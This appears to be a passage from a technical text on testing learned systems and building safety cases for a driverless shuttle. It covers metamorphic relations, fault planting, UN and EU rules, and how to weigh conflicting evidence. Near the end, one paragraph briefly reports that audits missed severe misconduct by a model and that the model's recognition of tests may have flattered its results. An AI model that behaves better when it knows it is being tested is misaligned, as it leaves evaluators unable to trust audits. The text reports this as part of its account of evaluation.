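Agents behave differently from run to run, so some testers have added a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten with the original request and in six out of ten with the reworded one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about 30% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. If the agent instead succeeded in 90 runs out of 100 with the original and 60 out of 100 with the reworded request, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

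### Where relations come from

Most relations come from experts who know what the system is for. A physicist knows that rotating an experiment should rotate its result, and a tax lawyer knows which changes to a household's income should raise its tax. Enişer designed a language called NOMOS in which experts can state such requirements for many kinds of learned system. Enişer used it to test models that translate programs between programming languages. One of the 38 requirements for these models is that renaming a function parameter must not change the number of parameters in the translation.

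Testers can also reuse relations that others have written. LLMorph's 36 relations all came from the catalogue of 191, and many worked on tasks nobody had proposed them for. Programmers' existing tests are another source, since they often contain a relation without stating it. For example, a programmer might test that making a text bold leaves its words unchanged. Zheng and colleagues describe a tool that finds such tests and turns them into relations that apply to any text.

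Language models can now suggest relations too. In an early study covered by the survey, ChatGPT suggested some correct relations for nine systems, but many of its suggestions were vague or wrong. In a larger study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested relations that human testers had overlooked, but also some that were plausible but wrong.

Results improve when experts and test runs filter the suggestions. For a program used in the safety design of heat and coolant systems, one such method recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. Zheng and colleagues warn that the main difficulty may become checking relations rather than inventing them. A wrong relation can do more damage than a missing one, because a computer will apply it to thousands of inputs and someone will have to investigate the false alarms.

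### Comparing relations

A relation's violation rate is a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose 40% of test cases violate one relation, but only 30% of those violations are real mistakes, while 15% violate another relation and 90% of those violations are real mistakes. The first relation reveals real mistakes in 12% of test cases and the second in 13.5%, so the second reveals slightly more despite its lower violation rate, with far fewer false alarms to review.

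Cho and colleagues recommend relations that produce many violations and few false positives. One such relation is that putting a text's nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen its sentiment. This requirement is debatable because it relies on the online convention that capitals express strong feeling. A company whose customers often type in capitals might prefer a model that ignores capitalization.

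Engineers can also plant known faults in copies of a program and count how many each relation exposes, as they do to check a falsification search. The table shows the result for five faulty sine programs, with *x* = 1.234 as the source input:

| Faulty program | sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* | sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* | sin 3*x* = 3 sin *x* − 4 sin³ *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats radians as degrees | Violation | Pass | Pass |
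| Returns twice the sine | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| Returns the cosine | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Drops the minus sign from negative sines | Pass | Violation | Violation |
| Always returns zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The relation for 3*x* exposes the most faults, but it misses the confusion between radians and degrees, which the relation sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* exposes. Relations that expose different faults are therefore more useful to testers than several that expose the same ones. Together, the three relations expose every fault except the program that always returns zero. An ordinary test with a known answer, such as sin(π/2) = 1, would expose that program.

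Realistic faults are harder to plant in a neural network. An engineer can damage some of its weights or train it on mislabelled pictures, but nobody knows how closely such damage resembles the mistakes the network already makes.

### What a violation proves

If a relation applies, two correct outputs must satisfy it. A violation therefore proves that at least one output is wrong, but it does not show which. In the glacier example, the model's first answer was right and the second was wrong. The obstacles Apollo lost could have been real, or they could have been false detections in the original frame.

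The argument fails if the relation does not apply to that pair of inputs, or if the outputs can differ and both be acceptable, as "son" and "successor" were. Before using a violation as a counterexample to a safety claim, a tester has to rule out both possibilities, usually by looking at the two inputs and their outputs.

Valid violations also give a minimum for the error rate. If a share *v* of pairs contains a valid violation, each of those pairs has at least one wrong output, so at least *v*/2 of all outputs are wrong. If the LLMorph study's rough estimate of 11% is right, at least 5.5% of the outputs were wrong. Violations don't give a maximum, because both outputs in a passing pair may be wrong.

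### What a pass leaves open

A detector that always reports an empty street satisfies every invariance relation, meaning every relation that requires the output to stay the same. Less extreme cases are common. Cho and colleagues used texts for which the right answers were already known, so they could check how often a relation held even though the source answer was wrong:

| Task | Pass, source answer right | Pass, source answer wrong | Violation, source answer right | Violation, source answer wrong |
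|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Rating sentiment | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Naming relationships | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |

Among the groups that passed, the source answer was wrong in 24% for question answering, 28% for judging whether a sentence follows, and 18% for sentiment. The last row looks much worse, but the dataset gave only one right answer for each relationship, so many of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable.

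Among the question-answering groups where the model answered the original question incorrectly, only about one in eight violated the relation. But in 9% of the groups, the model answered the original question correctly and still violated the relation. Some of those violations were false positives, while others were mistakes that a test on the original questions alone would have missed.

A model is particularly likely to make consistent mistakes when it has learned something false. If its training data named the wrong inventor for a machine, it may give that name however the tester phrases the question. Zheng and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of hallucination tests that rely on agreement between answers.

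Testers can reduce this problem by using relations that require the output to change. For example, they can paste a picture of a wheelchair user into a photograph of a street and require the detector to find one more person than before. A detector that always reports an empty street fails this test, and so does one that overlooks people in wheelchairs. AutoMT's requirement that a car slow down for a crash is similar. But a car that always slows down would pass it, so testers also need relations that require the output to stay the same.

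### Repairing a neural network after a violation

A programmer can trace a violation in the program that looks up numbers in a list to a faulty line of code and correct it, but a neural network has no such line to correct. When a detector misses a pedestrian in the rain, its answer depends on millions of weights, most of which also help it recognise people in dry weather.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that developers can sometimes deal with a violation through the software around a language model, by changing the model's instructions or filtering its output. If the cause lies in the model, they may have to train it further. Baidu's engineers likewise suggested more training on altered copies of the data when they confirmed the lidar error.

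DeepTest added fog and rain to a set of images and retrained one of its steering networks on two thirds of them, together with the network's original training data. On the remaining third, the network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. It also fell slightly on unaltered images, from 0.10 to 0.09.

The network had become more accurate on images from the same fog and rain filters. This does not show that it learned to handle real fog, or that it no longer fails on any particular image. The relation also becomes a weaker test once developers train a network to satisfy it, because training can reward matching answers even when they are wrong. DeepTest avoided this by using the human steering angles in retraining, which required the network to be accurate, but developers without labels can't do the same.

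They can instead leave the network unchanged and check the relation while the system is running. A car could process each camera image and its mirrored copy, and brake if the detector finds a person in either. This would prevent some misses, but it would double the computing work and cause more unnecessary braking. It would not help when the detector misses a person in both images.

Terragni also recommends testing the same relations after every update and tracking the violation rate. Suppose 15% of 2,000 pairs violate the relations before an update and 20% afterwards. The increase is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the testers reuse the same pairs, faulty follow-up inputs can't explain the increase either, because they were just as faulty before the update. The developers still don't know which weights are responsible, but they can go back to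 the previous version while they investigate.

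## How the kinds of evidence are combined and where they conflict

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and hospital. The maker has a proof about the emergency brake, a simulator search that found no collisions, and records from six months of trial runs. The town can't average these results, because they concern different parts of the shuttle and support different kinds of claim. It can ask the maker for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

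### Claims, evidence and doubts

According to *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024), a safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as inspections and test results, and reasoning that connects the two. The top claim is usually too broad for any test to support directly, so the maker repeatedly divides it into sub-claims until evidence supports each one.

In their safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) require a justification for each of these steps. Suppose the engineers tested last year's shuttle and the town is buying this year's. The results count only if the maker can justify treating the two as equivalent, for example because they have the same software, sensors and brakes.

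The case also records reasons for doubt, called defeaters. One kind is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle passing half a metre from a pedestrian when the claim is that it keeps a metre away. The other kind undermines the evidence for a claim. If a reviewer discovers that nobody has compared the simulator with the real route, the simulated runs no longer support the claim, though it may still be true. The maker can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on record for the town to weigh.

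### An example for a shuttle

The top claim might be that the shuttle can carry passengers along its 3-kilometre route, at up to 25 kilometres per hour and in visibility of at least 100 metres, without unreasonable risk to anyone. Five sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt removed | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency brake stops the shuttle in time | Proof for every speed up to 25 km/h | The controller may fail at some untested speed | The road may be more slippery than the proof assumes |
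| The planner keeps a metre from pedestrians while moving | Falsification, with no violation in 20,000 simulated crossings | The planner may have a fault that is easy to trigger | Real pedestrians may move differently |
| The perception software finds people | Metamorphic tests with mirrored, rainy and edited images | Rain or the side of the street may change what it finds | It may miss the same person in every version |
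| Service stops before fog blinds the detector | Limit exploration, in which misses began at 60 metres | The 100-metre rule may leave too little margin | Nobody tested low sun on a wet road |
| The whole shuttle works in traffic | Field trial of 20,000 km without an injury | The parts may not work together | Injuries may be too rare to have appeared yet |

The brake shows how a sound proof can leave a serious doubt. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes bite and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

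*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 25 kilometres per hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle's stopping distance is 8.1 metres. The maker can prove that the shuttle stops for anything its sensors report 10 metres ahead. On wet leaves the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the shuttle would need 14.1 metres. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about deceleration would be false. Measuring the grip along the route in November would test that assumption, which further work on the proof could not do.

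The field trial is the only evidence about the complete shuttle, but it provides only weak evidence about injuries. By the zero-failure bound, 20,000 kilometres without an injury show only that the rate is probably below one injury per 6,700 kilometres, a limit about 300 times the American rate of reported injuries. If an attendant on board had to press the stop button 12 times, the absence of injuries is also partly due to the attendant.

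Even if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim follows only if together they cover every serious hazard, and that coverage needs its own justification. Here the top claim doesn't follow, because a closing door could trap a passenger's coat and none of the sub-claims is about doors.

How much confidence the finished case deserves is mostly a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence from evidence and doubts "very much a research topic". Conservative Bayesian inference can help by turning the brake proof into a prior belief and updating it with the trial results, but someone must still decide how strong that prior belief should be.

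The case can also stop holding when conditions change. Wagner and Carlan distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion if true, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. If a nursery opens beside the route, the test results stay the same, but the premise about who crosses the road becomes false, so the argument is still valid but no longer sound.

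### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because the countries belong to two agreements. The new Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and lets each country decide how much of the regulation to put into its own law. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

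Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30 that they have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Both texts require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. After release, they must monitor the vehicles and report dangerous events. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that no single validation method is sufficient under these rules.

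The authorities can also run their own tests to confirm the maker's claims. Under a European Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests may be virtual and may take place inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. For the shuttle, an assessor might choose a visibility of 80 metres to see whether it stops running.

The January draft of the rules, as described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sets no numerical pass mark. It requires, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and its overall standard is a competent and careful human driver. That standard is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's crash comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the benchmark by a wide margin and still fail the draft's standard.

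Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected in February that this standard is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It asked for independent assessment and for companies to report their mileage as well as their crashes. Cruise never published its mileage.

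The objection is strongest where nobody outside the company reads the case before release. A European authority that must approve the vehicle can refuse until the maker answers its doubts, whereas an American regulator would usually start asking questions after something has gone wrong.

Serious crashes are too rare for reports from service to give early warning. The European Commission has therefore studied near misses and risky behaviour as indicators, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it measured how well the distance to the vehicle ahead separates crashes from normal driving. For a randomly chosen crash and stretch of normal driving, the distance ranks the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). The data come from human drivers, and driverless cars may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

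End-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing the manoeuvre, are a harder problem. In October, Japan proposed examining whether such systems need their own rules, citing the difficulty of seeing how they decide, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. An end-to-end shuttle would have no separate planner or perception software, so the maker could not provide separate evidence for those two rows of the table. The maker would have to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, which are the most expensive kind and the least able to rule out rare failures.

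### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in real use before they go on the market. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved automatically, unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test, which may last up to six months and be extended by up to another six.

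If one shuttle drives 20,000 kilometres in six months, about 160 shuttles would have to run for the full year without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than the American one. The time limit protects the public from an endless "trial" of an unapproved product, but it also keeps a small company from collecting much evidence about rare harms.

Article 60 originally covered stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. In 2026 the European Union extended it to AI in products under certain safety laws, including medical devices. Motor vehicles belong to a separate group covered by the EU AI Act's new *Article 60a*. Under that article, each country decides whether to allow such tests and must set up a framework for them first.

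The same reform postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 60 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's original general application date. Companies can therefore test under Article 60 well before they must meet the requirements the tests are meant to check.

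### An international specification for testing AI

Neither set of rules specifies which tests an engineer should run. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), also known as TS 42119-2, comes closer. It adapts an existing series of software testing standards to AI. The tester first lists the system's risks, chooses tests to match them, and documents both.

One such risk is concept drift, in which the input data change over time and the model's performance falls. For the shuttle, a tester might repeat the perception tests every season on new pictures from the route. The specification also covers tests of the data, such as label checks, and tests of the model, such as robustness checks. Separate parts of the series cover red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and text generators.

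Choosing tests by risk saves effort, but any risk that nobody lists goes untested. A tester could follow the procedure carefully and still overlook the shuttle's doors.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo describes its crash record as "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Its 2023 paper on this approach makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim and sorts hazards into three layers: faults in the vehicle's design and equipment, the way the car behaves in traffic, and how the service is run. The paper explains the method but does not include the full evidence, so outsiders can't check the argument Waymo makes before each release, although they can recalculate its crash rates.

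That argument matters more than the crash record when Waymo changes its software, because the record covers earlier versions. Before the August 2025 update, Waymo had to rely on other evidence that the new software was safe. Its taxis then drove past school buses, which showed that this evidence was incomplete. Such an event must count as a defeater in a safety case, and the repair should include finding out which test ought to have caught the problem.

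### When attacks and proofs disagree

Attacks and proofs can give very different figures for the robustness of the same network. The 2026 verification competition included 200 problems on small vision transformers. No attack succeeded on any of them, which gives a robustness of 100%, while the winner proved 123 of them robust, which gives 61.5%.

The figures are consistent because 100% is an upper bound, which better attacks can only lower, and 61.5% is a lower bound, which better proof tools can only raise. In the 77 cases without a proof, there may be a successful attack that nobody has found.

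Only the 123 support a guarantee that no tampering within the stated size will change the answer. An estimate of what present-day attackers can do should draw on the attacks and allow for attackers with more time than the researchers had.

Neither figure is a good basis for choosing a shuttle's network. Networks trained for stronger proofs tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, so a town that insists on the strongest proofs could make its shuttle more dangerous if it mostly meets ordinary pedestrians.

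### When the simulator and the road disagree

Suppose the planner comes too close in 10 of 10,000 simulated crossings (0.1%) and in 4 of 200 crossings on the real route (2%). If the true rate on the route were 0.1%, four or more failures would occur in only about one of every 18,000 sets of 200 crossings. Either the simulator is wrong or its crossings are easier than the real ones.

In deciding whether to open the service, the town should rely on the road results over the simulated ones. The road estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%, but even the bottom of that range is five times the simulated rate. The larger number of simulated runs makes the simulated estimate more precise but not more accurate.

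The engineers can still use the simulator to compare two versions of the planner if the simulator's errors affect both in much the same way. They can check this by driving both versions on a track and seeing whether the one that did better in simulation also does better on the track.

If the simulator finds a collision and the road trial doesn't, the engineers should take the collision seriously until they have reproduced the scenario on a track and found that the shuttle avoids the collision. A clean record over 200 crossings is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, so it is only weak evidence against a specific simulated failure.

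Waymo's results from simulation and from the road conflict. Its software did well in simulations of past human crashes, but its taxis drove into lanes closed for construction on real freeways. Road driving is better than these simulations at revealing the software's own mistakes.

### When good tests come before failures in use

A failure in use refutes any claim that such a failure can't happen, whatever earlier tests showed, but it may be weak evidence of how the system performs on average. When the Austin school district had to decide whether to ask Waymo to keep its taxis off the road at school travel times, their illegal passes of school buses were better evidence than millions of miles without a serious crash, because most of those miles involved no school bus. The crash record deserves more weight in deciding whether to ban the taxis altogether.

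Anthropic's pre-release audits of Claude Mythos 5 did not predict the severe misconduct that the UK AI Security Institute later saw. A laboratory deciding whether to give the model open internet access with its safeguards off should rely on the Institute's runs, which took place under those conditions. Those runs are a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary conversation. The audits are more relevant to that, although the model's recognition of tests may have made the results look too favorable.

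Tests sometimes measure a tool's ability accurately but fail to predict its benefit. Language models did well on written medical cases, but patients' recovery barely changed in the trial at the Nairobi clinics. A health service deciding whether to buy such a tool should rely on the trial. The tool's developers can still infer from the written cases that its advice is probably not the weakest part.

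### Whether different methods share blind spots

People who favour using many kinds of evidence argue that each kind has different weaknesses. A simulator search can find a rare collision that would never occur in a six-month trial, and the trial can include a kind of pedestrian that the simulator doesn't contain. The UN rules are based on this reasoning.

Sceptics reply that the methods are less separate than they look, which would make combining them less effective. Suppose falsification and metamorphic testing each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of these faults escape both, and a third independent method of the same quality would reduce this to 0.1%.

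Now suppose that both take their scenes from one simulator, and that 5% of dangerous faults can't appear in it, such as a camera misled by real glare. Each method still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 5.3%.

No number of further tests in the same simulator can bring that below 5%.

Engineers can check whether two methods miss the same faults by planting known faults in a system. Suppose they plant 40, of which falsification misses 8 and metamorphic testing misses 10. If the misses were unrelated, about two faults would go undetected by both methods. If six do, the methods probably tend to miss the same kinds of fault, since six or more would go undetected by chance only about once in 800 times.

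The sceptics are right that nobody should multiply the miss rates without evidence that the methods miss faults independently. But adding methods still helps, since even in the example a second one cuts the missed faults from 10% to 5.3%. An engineer looking for faults should add any method that takes few resources. A regulator deciding how much to trust a clean result should ask what all the tests had in common, and trust it only slightly more after a fifth test in the same simulator.

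A shared list of hazards is harder to avoid than a shared simulator. If the maker's engineers based the proof, the searches and the weather tests on one list that omits the doors, all three will omit them too. The field trial doesn't depend on the list in the same way, but six months may pass without a door trapping a coat. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, to uncover doubts. The town could give that job to people who had no part in the design, starting with its own bus drivers, who have seen doors trap coats.
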